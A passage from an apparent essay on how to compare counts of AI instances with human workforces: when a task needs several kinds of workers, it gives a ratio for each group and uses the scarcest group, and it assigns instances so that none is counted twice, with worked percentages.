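The main objection to the rule is that its second step requires choosing one activity, while most important claims depend on several. One such claim is that AI will speed up the construction of its own data centres, which engineers have to design, planners have to approve, and electricians have to wire. AI instances might soon outnumber the engineers and be able to do most of their work, but without robots they can't replace any of the electricians.

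The best reply is to give a ratio for each group and explain whether the task requires all of the activities or just one. If all of them are necessary and people can't easily switch between them, as in construction, the lowest ratio is the most informative, because the scarcest kind of worker limits how fast the work gets done. Averaging the ratios would hide a shortage of electricians. If any one activity would be enough, the highest ratio matters more. A group that wanted to steal an AI model could break into the servers or bribe an employee, and defenders with plenty of staff to prevent one might still fail to stop the other.

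It helps to choose the groups before calculating anything, because a writer with several ratios can still quote only the most dramatic. It also helps to divide the AIs among the activities so that no instance counts twice. For example, if 6% of the 100 million did research, 1% did cybersecurity and 93% did other paid work, the 6 million doing research would equal 55% of the world's researchers. The 1 million doing cybersecurity would equal 18% of its cybersecurity workers, and the remaining 93 million would equal 2.6% of all employed people. Reporting the full 100 million as 9 times the number of researchers, 18 times the number of cybersecurity workers and 2.8% of employed people would count every instance three times.
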